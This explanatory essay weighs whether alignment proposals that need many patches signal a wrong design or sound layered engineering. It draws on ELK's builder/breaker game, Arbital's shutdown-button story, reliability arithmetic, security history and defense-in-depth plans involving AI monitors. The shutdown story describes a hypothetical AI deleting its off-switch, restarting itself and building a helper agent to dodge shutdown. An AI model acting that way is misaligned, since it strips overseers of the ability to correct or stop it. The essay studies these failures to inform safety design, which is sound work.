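# How to Judge AI Alignment Proposals That Need a Separate Fix for Each Flaw

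## What a patched proposal is, and the two ways add-ons combine

An alignment proposal is a plan for designing or training an AI system, together with an argument that the system will do what its makers intend. The plan might be to reward a model for answers that people rate highly, or to have two models argue in front of a human judge. Developers can test parts of a proposal by building the system and watching what it does. But many proposals are meant to work for systems more capable than any that exist, where an experiment would come too late or be impossible. So researchers also test proposals on paper by looking for a counterexample, which is a real or imagined case in which people follow the proposal and the result is still bad.

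When someone finds a counterexample to a proposal, its defenders usually keep the central idea, or core, and add a mechanism to handle that case. After a few rounds, the proposal consists of a core and a list of add-ons. Critics tend to treat the list as evidence against the core, while defenders see it as the ordinary work of making an idea robust.

A patch is an add-on meant to answer a specific counterexample, while a layer is an add-on meant to prevent a harm that other safeguards also guard against.

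### Testing a plan by argument

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works largely on alignment theory, developed a form of this testing that other researchers have since adopted. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes ARC's research as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train a model, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. In the paper's running example, an AI system operates the machinery of an imaginary vault to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible course of action, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos rate well. But a video can look fine even when the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the system to report facts that its predictions already take into account but that the camera doesn't show.

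A round of the game has five steps. First, the builder proposes a strategy, which here is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions, on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answers, and hope that it stays honest on scenes they can't follow. The breaker then describes a test case, which specifies how the prediction model and the human each reason about the world. Next, the builder says which reporter the training should produce in that case, which is one that translates the model's own picture of events into human terms. The breaker replies with a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead, one that answers with whatever a human watching the video would believe. The two reporters give identical answers on the training scenes, so nothing in the data favors the honest one. Finally, the builder may argue that the scenario is inconsistent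 or implausible. If that argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

In ELK, the breaker's counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives a plainly wrong answer.

The rules don't say how far the builder's next strategy must differ from the last, so it could have a new core or be the old core with a patch. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced ARC's prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas, asked for a strategy that handled every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would have to come up with a new one. A clever patch could meet that requirement. This seems a reasonable way to buy ideas, but a winning entry might be no closer to a full solution than the strategy it replaced.

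Some counterexamples do count against a proposal's core idea. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between a plausible algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. Where he can, he looks for a story that rules out a whole class of algorithms. Similarly, Demski writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) that a breaker, who looks for flaws in a builder's proposal, should find counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. A minor technical objection is therefore mildly encouraging for the builder, because a breaker who could have shown that the whole plan was doomed should have done that instead.

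Demski also says that the builder's argument for safety should state its assumptions, make each as plausible as possible, and use as few as possible, because every extra one is another way for the plan to fail. The breaker can then attack in two ways, by describing a plausible case in which an assumption is false, or by finding a case that fits all the assumptions and still ends badly. To answer the second kind of attack, the builder can argue more carefully from the existing assumptions or add another. A patch generally takes the riskier option of adding one, because it assumes that the new mechanism works.

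Christiano and colleagues accept any counterexample that is possible, however unlikely. If the prediction model could work the way the breaker describes, the strategy must handle it. They fear that a method that works for human-level systems may fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also expect to make faster progress this way, because simple extreme cases are easy to reason about. Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of disastrous failure.

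Demski points out that the game also works with probabilities. The builder then claims only that the plan is probably safe, and has to state the assumption behind dismissing any counterexample as far-fetched. The breaker asks whether that counterexample and others like it are, taken together, still too likely to ignore.

The two versions of the game can lead to different verdicts on the same plan. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behavior produces an honest agent with certainty, even when the feedback is perfect. In the worst-case game, this rules out all proposals that rely only on such feedback. Someone playing with probabilities will still want to know how often such training produces an honest agent, because the proof only rules out certainty.

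Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Demski's essay that the game leads people to contorted schemes when a simple one might have worked. They assume that one speculative danger is real, design around it, and then assume the next. Turner would rather find out by experiment which training conditions produce the danger. Demski replied that the builder is free to make that argument, and that any fault lies with players who treat every counterexample as decisive. Demski is right about the rules, but Turner's complaint still matters for patched proposals, because a long list of add-ons may result as much from the breaker's imagination as from any weakness in the core.

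### The shutdown button

The standard example of patching involves an off switch. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, asks for an advanced AI system that suspends itself safely when someone presses a button, and that neither objects to the button nor tries to prevent its use. This is hard because almost any goal gives the system a reason to keep running. Even a machine with a goal as modest as bringing someone coffee can't achieve that goal once the machine is off.

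Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes programmers who start by writing a shutdown function into an AI system's code. Once the system can modify itself, it deletes the function, since it will achieve more of its goal if nobody can turn it off. The programmers patch the utility function, the scale on which the system ranks outcomes, so that it loses a million points if it deletes the shutdown function or stops it from operating. The system then leaves the function alone and writes a new one that restarts the system after the shutdown is complete, which technically doesn't stop the shutdown function from operating. The programmers add another penalty of a million points for continuing to operate after a shutdown. The system responds by building a separate agent that keeps pursuing the goal while the original is off.

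Each patch here does its job. The penalty for deletion, for example, stops deletion. But neither penalty removes the system's reason for avoiding shutdown, so its best remaining option is very similar to the one the programmers just blocked. Arbital calls a problem "patch-resistant" when simple fixes tend to move it elsewhere, and adds that such a problem may still have a solution.

The story is invented, and its programmers are a little slow to notice problems. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives stronger evidence of the difficulty, in the form of three theorems. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. Arbital's programmers never get to the second flaw, causing the button to be pressed. A system could gain from being off, and neither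 of their penalties would discourage it from getting someone to press the button.

### In series and in parallel

Suppose the programmers carry on and patch the helper too. The system is now safe only if the penalty for deletion works and the penalty for restarting works and the ban on helpers works. Add-ons that must all work are in series, like components along a single wire. NIST's *Series model*, a page in the reliability handbook of the US standards agency, gives the rule for such a system: if the components fail independently, multiply their reliabilities. Write p1 for the probability that one add-on works, p2 for the next, and so on up to pn. Then

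probability of safety = p1 × p2 × … × pn

If ten add-ons each work independently with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten work is about 0.60. The proposal as a whole would then fail about two times in five, even though each add-on would look reliable when inspected alone.

Adding a patch doesn't in itself make the system less safe, even though the product shrinks as the list grows. The flaw was already there, and patching it is better than leaving it uncovered. The product shrinks because more separate things have to go right. Each factor should also allow for the chance that the flaw never causes trouble. If each of the ten flaws has only a 50% chance of being real, each factor of 0.95 becomes 0.975 and the product rises to about 0.78. This adjustment puts a number on Turner's complaint about worst-case reasoning, which treats every flaw as real.

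Add-ons are in parallel when any one that works is enough. The harm then gets through only if all of them fail. With q1, q2 and so on for their probabilities of failure, and independence again,

probability of failure = q1 × q2 × … × qn

Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in a thousand. Extra cameras in the vault would be add-ons of this sort, since a theft goes unseen only if every camera misses it. Christiano and colleagues think it prudent to install many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on them, because the approach may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also think it needlessly dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

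Both formulas assume that add-ons fail independently. *Product Rule*, a help page from the engineering-software company PTC, explains that when a shared cause makes several components fail together, a series is more reliable than its formula implies and a parallel group is less reliable. NIST also assumes that the engineer knows how often each component fails. Manufacturers can measure that for a pump, but nobody has such a record for a penalty term in a machine that doesn't exist yet, so 0.95 and 0.1 only illustrate how add-ons combine and aren't estimates.

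Alignment researchers already use this distinction under other names. In a 2024 overview of its research, ARC separates subproblems that combine "conjunctively", where a solution needs all of them, from those that combine "disjunctively", where any one will do. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists five ingredients of ARC's plan and marks the fifth, a tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons, as optional. A critic who counted all five as requirements would overstate what the plan needs.

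Mixed arrangements are common, and the arrangement can matter more than the parts. Demski imagines three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each resting on a different pair of the assumptions. If any one assumption turns out to be false, one argument still stands. If each assumption independently holds with probability 0.9, at least one argument stands with probability 0.972, compared with 0.729 for a single argument that needs all three assumptions. Demski warns that this kind of margin is easy to fake, because people can always find more arguments by accepting worse ones.

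The same mechanism can be a patch for one flaw and a layer against another. For example, a monitor might watch the computers around the system and stop any program nobody has approved. If the programmers have no other defense against the outside helper, the monitor is a patch, and safety depends on it. The monitor is only a layer against the restarting function, because a penalty already covers that flaw.

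Suppose three patches cover three flaws and each works with probability 0.9, so the probability that all three work is 0.729. Add a monitor that also works with probability 0.9 and, when it works, stops all three harms. Harm now occurs only if the monitor and at least one patch fail, so the probability of safety rises to about 0.97. If the breaker then finds a fourth flaw that only the monitor covers, that probability drops to exactly 0.9, even though the monitor hasn't changed. The monitor stops all four harms when it works, but when it fails, the fourth flaw stays open however well the patches work. Counting add-ons would miss this, so a reader has to check, for each flaw, what else would stop the harm if the add-on failed.

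People tend to draw one of three conclusions from a long list of add-ons. Some take it as a sign that the design is wrong. Arbital leans toward this view in hoping for a set of safety measures that work "without endless patching". Others regard stacking imperfect safeguards as ordinary good engineering, because no single mechanism is ever perfect. A third group thinks the length of the list matters very little and that a proposal should be judged by what each add-on does.

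## The case that a growing list of patches points to a wrong design

People who take a long list of patches as a sign of a wrong design worry that the flaws share a source the patches don't address, so that blocking one flaw lets another appear. They can hold this view without objecting to any single patch. Arbital traces most alleged cases of patch resistance to one of two sources. One is a goal that makes many routes to the same harm attractive. In the shutdown story, each penalty sent the system to its nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option that most resembles the forbidden one without being prohibited itself.

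The other source is the complexity of human values. In an example from Arbital, programmers want an AI system to do good. Because happy people tend to smile, the programmers build a system that tries to increase smiling, and it proposes forcing people's mouths into smiles. They switch to a more complicated goal, producing the brain states that usually go with smiling, and the system proposes giving everyone heroin. After they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that would make the body produce its own opiates. They then explain that happiness should come from events that naturally cause it, and the system proposes putting everyone in a simulated world.

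This system is looking for whatever scores highest on a rule, not resisting anyone. The rule differs from what the programmers want, but it looked sensible because the two agree well enough in ordinary life. The top-scoring outcome is usually an extreme one, where nothing keeps them in agreement, and if the programmers exclude it, the system moves to the next extreme. Arbital attributes this to what people want having many independent parts, so that getting one part right does little for the rest. In mathematics, by contrast, a system that can prove Fermat's Last Theorem and a few other very hard results on its own can probably work out Gödel's theorem too, without a programmer adding it as a special case.

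Arbital also warns that anything programmers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break badly at a much higher level. Suppose the system with the shutdown button can't yet build a second agent. After two patches it passes every test, because the patches penalize every way it can currently avoid shutdown. The results are accurate for this system, but they would mislead developers about a successor that can build a second agent. Developers under pressure to get something running quickly are especially likely to stop once the tests pass.

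That warning is persuasive for penalties, which close off options one at a time, but less so for a patch that changes the system's goals. If a patch really removed the system's incentive to avoid shutdown, it wouldn't matter how many new ways to avoid shutdown the next version could find.

### The exceptions that causal models replaced

Arbital offers a precedent from the history of AI. Suppose either a burglar or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. Someone who hears the alarm suspects a burglar, but mostly drops the suspicion on learning of an earthquake. Early AI researchers tried to reproduce this reasoning in first-order logic, a language of facts and strict rules. In that language, a new fact can add conclusions but can't cancel any, so if an alarm implies a burglar, it still implies one during an earthquake.

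Researchers therefore devised "nonmonotonic" logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. They could now write an exception for earthquakes, but the next situation needed another, and the approach became what Arbital calls "an endless nightmare of special cases".

Causal models handle the alarm without any exceptions. The programmer draws one arrow from burglary to the alarm and another from earthquake to the alarm, and attaches probabilities. Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1 percent chance of happening tonight, independently, and that either is certain to set off the alarm. Then

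probability of a burglary, given the alarm = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.50

Someone who also knows about the earthquake should return to a 0.01 probability of a burglary, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm whether or not a burglar came. Nobody had to write a rule saying that an earthquake can explain an alarm. If a faulty battery can also set off the alarm, the programmer adds one more arrow, from the battery to the alarm, with its probabilities.

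The precedent is good evidence that many special cases can come from a missing idea. But it's a single case, picked by people who already knew which approach had succeeded. Researchers still writing exceptions might have guessed that something was missing, but the exceptions alone wouldn't have led them to causal models.

Arbital's account of human values also weakens the parallel. Causal models worked because the alarm problem has a compact solution. If human values have many independent parts, they may have no compact description, and even the right design would need a long list or a lot of learning. The hope expressed on Arbital is to find other safety ideas that are simple enough to specify or learn, and that together make a powerful system safe.

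### Hiding the password file or hashing it

Yudkowsky argued for redesign in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017. Coral, a computer security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to write. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second won't find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may. Coral thinks the attacker's searching matters more than the attacker's hostility. Yudkowsky can therefore apply the lesson to AI, since a capable system looking for the best way to achieve a goal is also searching, and may reach states that its designers never imagined.

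Coral's main example is a computer that has to check passwords. A programmer who imagines a thief reading the password file will put the file in a specially protected part of the disk. Coral calls this "ordinary paranoia", which means thinking of attacks and blocking them. But the protection is new code that may have its own bugs, and there may be a way to read the disk that bypasses the code. Amber suggests encrypting the file, but then the computer has to keep the key somewhere, and the thief can try to steal that instead.

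Coral's solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes whatever they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the computer will accept as a password, so the argument for the system's security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

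Amber asks whether hiding two things isn't still safer than hiding one. Coral asks why, in that case, they shouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. A thief who has the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other keys the same way. The code for hiding the fourth key may even contain the bug that lets the thief in. Coral also describes an amateur who applies twenty homemade ciphers in sequence, believing they can't all be breakable. An intern at the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, breaks the result in an afternoon.

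The seven keys are add-ons in parallel, since a thief needs all of them. So Yudkowsky's objection covers some layers as well as patches.

Yudkowsky also gives an example from a discussion about how to keep a growing AI system from doing too much unsupervised thinking if it made a breakthrough overnight. The other person replied that such rapid improvement seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that designers shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount, until a programmer has checked the results. If that mechanism works, it doesn't matter whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond.

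This fix is itself an extra mechanism, so a reader who counted add-ons would rate the design lower for it. Yudkowsky rates the design higher because the fix replaces a guess about how fast AI can improve with an assumption about whether a gauge and a brake work. That assumption could still be false, as he admits, but engineers can at least examine a gauge. He wants to keep the list of assumptions short, and that list often grows with the list of patches but doesn't have to.

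LessWrong's *Security Mindset*, a wiki entry that Demski last edited in 2022, says that a good security argument has few assumptions, that each is very certain, and that the conclusion is a meaningful guarantee. The first two criteria match Demski's advice to builders. The third excludes arguments that are sound but prove too little. For example, "The system won't delete its shutdown function" may follow from one or two solid assumptions, and each later patch may support an equally solid conclusion about the flaw it fixes. But the programmers want to know whether they can turn the system off, and these conclusions answer that question only if the list of flaws is complete.

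Yudkowsky's argument still allows for backup defenses. Coral would hash the passwords and also stop people from reading the file, in case the hash function has a hidden weakness. Coral would even "salt" the hashes, mixing in random data to make weak passwords harder to guess from a stolen file. Coral approves of this defense in depth as long as the extra parts don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. But one line of defense should be strong enough by itself.

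Coral also says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. If an argument depends on two independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, there is about a 90 percent chance that both are true. That argument is more likely to hold than one that depends on a single assumption that is 70 percent likely to be true.

On this account, a list of add-ons counts against a proposal mainly when the core would be unsafe without them. This objection is narrower and easier to defend than a complaint about the number of patches, but it sets a standard that may be impossible to meet. Coral could use hashing, which already existed, but alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent. If a system would do harm once it became powerful enough, Yudkowsky advises designing a different one.

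Following that advice takes a lot of time. In the dialogue's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral says that a team can't add robustness to a system as an afterthought, and that building it into a new kind of system takes at least two extra years or 50 percent more development time, whichever is less. Coral accepts that the extra time isn't worthwhile for software that can't destroy anything important, where fixing bugs as they appear is a better use of limited resources. A commenter on the sequel thought this exception applies to a lot of software. Banks, for example, lose money to fraud every year and still turn down the elaborate precautions that experts recommend, because the losses are a tiny part of their costs. So the case for redesign depends partly on the stakes, and it is strongest where developers couldn't recover from a single failure.

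### Penetrate and patch

Security engineers were arguing about this well before Yudkowsky's dialogue. In *The Network Police Blotter*, Marcus Ranum (2000) described the usual practice of finding a bug, fixing it and finding another as "kludging your way into heaven" (a kludge is a clumsy fix). His *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) lists "penetrate and patch" as the third dumb idea. Ranum objects that the practice only leaves a system "toughened by trial and error" and doesn't improve its design. Programmers also tend to fix buggy software by adding code and seldom remove any.

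Ranum argued that if penetrate and patch worked, Internet Explorer should have run out of security bugs. Yet by his rough count, people had been finding two or three a month for ten years. The mail programs Postfix and Qmail had had very few. Their designers had divided them into compartments with separate permissions to protect the parts from one another.

Errata Security called the test unfair in a 2008 rebuttal, *Why the "Penetrate and Patch" idea is not only great, but also essential*, because developers keep adding new code and new code brings new bugs. It said the industry would have run out of bugs to fix if it had stopped development and spent ten years fixing Windows 98. It also argued that good testers draw general lessons from particular holes. Testers who break in through a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, should recommend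 protections against overflows in general as well as a fix for that one. And telling people to do it right the first time is useless if they don't yet know what right is. Alignment researchers are mostly in that position, so a run of patches may be how they learn what the core should have been.

Ranum's test is worth revisiting now that AI can help find software vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that one release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that developers found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that developers can finally find them all.

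Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, predicted that the number of vulnerabilities will keep rising as AI gets better at finding them, and then fall as they run out. Microsoft fixed 570 in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. According to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, it fixed more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November, compared with around 100 a month a year earlier. One lower month proves little, but if the count keeps falling while programmers keep writing new code, Ranum was wrong to think that patching never ends.

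Some security specialists draw the opposite lesson from the flood of bugs that AI is finding. In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Niels Provos (2026) argues that faster patching can't keep up with discovery by AI, and that designers should use structural rules that make whole classes of bug irrelevant. Jack Cable said at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026 that nearly all the flaws AI models find belong to familiar classes, so a control that prevents a class also covers flaws nobody has found yet. Gaynor argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that fixing vulnerabilities one by one takes teams away from other projects. Mozilla has adopted Rust, a programming language that prevents some very common kinds of bug, but it still fixes bugs individually because it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

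The security record is less direct evidence about alignment than either side might like. Most browser bugs are programmers' mistakes, and fixing one doesn't give the browser a reason to produce another, whereas the system with the shutdown button has such a reason. Even if Mozilla finds every bug in Firefox, that won't weaken Arbital's argument about goals. Ten years of bugs in Internet Explorer, likewise, may show only that it was large, old and constantly changing.

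### How deep a fix has to go

Isaac King (2024), in *Duct Tape security*, describes a car that shakes when driven. The owner buys a pillow for the seat, adds a tray for the things that fall off the dashboard, and puts tape over a crack. King calls these duct-tape solutions because they treat symptoms and leave the cause. Governments use them too. In 1955 some American traders cornered the onion market, bet on a fall in the price and then flooded the market, which cost many farmers money. The government banned trading in onion futures (contracts to buy or sell onions at a later date), but King notes that the next person to try the scheme could use tomatoes.

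Deciding how deep a fix has to go is harder than calling something a symptom after the fact. King considers a structure that fails because one screw breaks. Engineers could reinforce the screw, or they could repair the faulty simulation in which the screw held and recheck every other component. They could also use several testing methods that won't all fail in the same way. Or the company could hire safety professionals with the authority to find out why its design process was so poor. King accepts that one can always ask "why?" again, so there may be no single root cause. A fix counts as duct tape if it's so narrow that something else will obviously go wrong, or if a deeper fix wouldn't take much more effort.

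One of King's own examples shows that whether a fix is good enough depends on the circumstances. A program for checking the precision of decimal numbers failed on 0.07, because computers store many decimals only approximately. Someone suggested multiplying by a constant that happened to give the right answer for 0.07, but this moved the error to other numbers, such as 0.29. King preferred to round off anything past the fifteenth decimal place. A commenter had expected King to call that duct tape too. King agreed that the cutoff was arbitrary but defended it because it worked for every input the program would receive.

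That's a good defense for a small program, but not for an AI system that will face situations nobody has foreseen. Here King's distinction supports the critics of patching, since a narrow fix is safe only when someone knows how narrow the problem is.

King makes the same criticism of chatbots. Someone finds a new way to get an inappropriate reply, the company adds the case to its training data, and someone else finds another. King concedes that with enough examples the model might learn to generalize, but calls the prospect "iffy". This concession matters because a penalty in Arbital's story covers one act, whereas a training example can change a model's behavior in cases that nobody listed. If each round of training also makes failures rarer in situations the training didn't include, the company is teaching the model something general, and a long list of examples doesn't show that the design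 is wrong.

### When multiplying doubts misleads

A critic with a long list of add-ons may want to give each one a probability of working and multiply the probabilities. This can go wrong in a way Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates with a failed forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican nominee for president. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and so about a 2 percent chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75 percent.

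Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance. His mistake was in the later factors, each of which should be the probability of passing that stage given that Trump had already passed the earlier ones. A candidate who has passed four hard stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed. Some stages can turn out to be unnecessary, as with Silver's sixth, a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

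Suppose a patched proposal really has a 90 percent chance of working, and a critic divides it into 20 requirements. To arrive at 90 percent, the critic has to give each requirement a probability of about 99.5 percent, assuming that the earlier ones hold. A critic who gives each one 95 percent, believing that no one should be more confident than that, will arrive at 36 percent.

Dependence between patches can matter just as much. The figure of 0.60 for ten patches at 0.95 each is correct only if the patches are independent. Suppose instead that all ten work if the designers have understood the system's goals and all ten fail otherwise, and that there is a 95 percent chance the designers have understood them. Each patch still works with probability 0.95, but the probability that all ten work is now also 0.95.

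Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's requirements is valid when every requirement is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier requirements are met. An extra requirement can't make a plan more likely to succeed, so Yudkowsky can consistently ask for few assumptions and distrust small probabilities produced by multiplying many factors. But a critic can't infer a low chance of success from the number of patches alone. The better argument that a design is wrong concerns flaws nobody has listed yet, which the multiplication doesn't include.

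### What would count against the view

If a list of patches points to a wrong design, researchers should find that each new failure resembles the one just patched and serves the same end. For example, a system blocked from preventing its own shutdown might restart itself afterward. If the failures are unrelated, they are more likely to be separate mistakes, which developers may be able to fix one at a time.

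If the design is wrong, patches should also stop working as systems become more capable. Researchers could test this by applying the same patches, unchanged, to a series of stronger models. If a patch kept working through several large jumps in capability, that would count against Arbital's warning, at least for patches of that kind. A better core design should make many patches unnecessary at once, which researchers could test by removing them and checking whether the old failures return.

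Critics care most about their prediction that patches will fail in a system far more capable than any developers have tested. It is also the hardest to check. Until such a system exists, a critic can explain away every patch that works by saying that the models aren't capable enough yet. To make their view testable, critics would have to say in advance which patch they expect to fail and at what level of capability.

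## The case that stacking imperfect safeguards is sound engineering

Yudkowsky accepts backup defenses as long as one line of defense would hold by itself. People who favor stacking safeguards doubt that anyone can build such a line for a technology as complicated as AI. They point to industries where every part sometimes fails but engineers still avoid most accidents by making sure no single failure is enough to cause one.

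### Levels, barriers and holes

Engineers brought defense in depth to nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now divides it into five levels, listed in the trade journal NEI Magazine. Operators first try to prevent departures from normal operation. If one happens anyway, they detect and control it. If that fails, safety systems and procedures should protect the reactor core from damage. The fourth level limits the consequences of an accident, and the fifth limits the harm from radiation. Plants also have physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public, and *The Principle Of Defence-in-Depth In The Perspective Of Probabilistic Safety Analyses* (Vitázková and Cazzoli, 2014) counts four.

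A layer can consist of people as well as machines. In its foreword, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) calls for levels of protection that correct or compensate for failures "whether organizational, behavioural or equipment related". A badly trained crew therefore counts as a failure, just as a stuck valve does.

The list of levels has grown over time, and Vitázková and Cazzoli trace much of the change to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, Veneau and colleagues concluded that the concept had proved its worth and that the industry should apply it more strongly. They work for EDF, a French company that runs reactors, so they were unlikely to conclude otherwise. Still, most engineers in the nuclear industry regard its growing list of safeguards as progress.

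The best-known illustration of this idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each barrier is represented by a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses by holes that open and close at random. A hazard causes harm only when the holes in all the slices line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* describes Reason's two kinds of weakness. Active failures are errors or violations by frontline workers. Latent failures, such as a flawed design or a poor management decision, can go unnoticed for years.

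Suppose an AI developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers, and has staff review suspicious accounts. The training may not have covered a certain kind of request, and there may be a weekend when nobody reads the alerts. Neither gap matters much alone. Harm gets through when someone makes that kind of request on that weekend and the filter also misses the answer.

The picture can cause confusion about terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the slices as layers "in series" because a threat meets them one after another, but in the engineering sense they are in parallel.

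In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue for stacking techniques as parallel parts, so that the whole system fails only if every technique fails. A single technique might fail one time in 100, but ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in 10 billion. They add that no single technique could match that rate in practice, because every technique depends on people who write code and on physical devices that break.

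Layers are also easier to test. Suppose engineers want a failure rate below one in a million. To be 95 percent confident that a single safeguard meets that target, they would need about 3 million trials in a row without a failure. Six independent safeguards that each fail less than one time in ten would together meet the same target, and engineers could be 95 percent confident of any one safeguard's rate after 29 trials in a row without a failure. Those tests wouldn't show that the six are independent, though.

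The arithmetic also leaves out safeguards that reduce the harm from a failure rather than its likelihood. Nuclear engineers rely on these in the fourth and fifth levels of the IAEA's scheme. Such safeguards can be worth having even if they never prevent a failure.

### What AI developers say about layers

Dung and Mai contrast defense in depth with what they call the unitary model of AI safety, the search for one extremely dependable technique. They think the field has been moving away from that search. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) already applied the Swiss cheese model to AI and rejected the hope of a "monolithic airtight solution". Advanced AI also has three features that, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), industries with layered defenses tend to share: costly failures, complex systems, and uncertainty about where the next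 threat will come from.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defense in depth among the company's core principles: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." OpenAI says it borrows the approach from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, and that all the layers would have to fail for a safety incident to occur. It teaches the model some of these layers, including core safety values, how to handle conflicting instructions, and resistance to hostile inputs. Other layers are outside the model, such as monitoring after release and information security. In an October 2025 livestream (partly transcribed in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*), OpenAI sorted its safety work into five layers, from what the model fundamentally cares about to the security of the whole system around it.

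Google DeepMind's plan, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), has two lines of defense. The first is to try to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend, using AI systems to help people judge its work. Shah and colleagues expect that "in practice there will remain some holes", so the second is to treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, with limits on what it can access and monitors that pass suspicious behavior to more capable reviewers.

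Shah and colleagues say they chose this approach because others, though they might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, may not be ready in time. They think it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030, so they want safeguards that developers could add to today's training methods at short notice. Yudkowsky would have developers take extra time to build robustness in, but Shah and colleagues plan for the possibility that developers won't have that time.

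They also answer Arbital's warning that patches will break at a much higher level of capability. They assume AI won't become dramatically more capable in a single step unless developers also make a very large jump in computing power or research effort. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each new system and discover flawed assumptions before the stakes rise much further. The plan only has to work for the next few generations of systems, not for an arbitrarily capable one. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for layers depend on a forecast about AI progress, which is the sort of assumption Yudkowsky wanted designers to avoid.

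*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts from more than 30 countries helped to guide, gives defense in depth a more official standing and explains it through infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes, but together they reduce infections substantially. For AI, a developer might combine a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs. Some layers lie outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues think layers help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. They expect less from them against systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

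Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes the case more bluntly in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He expects no "magic" insight to solve AI safety, just as none has solved computer security. Developers will have to build safety into training, everyday use and monitoring, and much of that work has to start early. For example, an AI system that excels at finding software flaws helps little if nobody has built a way to distribute the fixes.

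Barak also defends long lists of rules. Countries and companies don't derive every decision from one or two principles, appealing as that would be. US laws and regulations fill hundreds of thousands of pages, and courts settle the contradictions. On this view, we should expect an AI system with a complicated job to need a long specification. But the comparison depends on the courts as much as on the written rules. Where the rules are unclear, Barak wants an AI system to follow their spirit in a way that ordinary people would find reasonable. A system that did this would close many gaps that its designers never noticed, whereas the system in Arbital's shutdown story obeyed each new rule and then looked for the next gap. The hard part is getting a system to care about the spirit of its rules, which adding more rules won't achieve.

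His argument for monitoring is stronger. Someone trying to get dangerous help from a model that refuses only has to succeed once. Someone trying to avoid detection has to succeed with every request. Suppose a monitor notices a bad request just one time in ten, independently each time, and a harmful project takes 50 requests. The chance of getting through all 50 unnoticed is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

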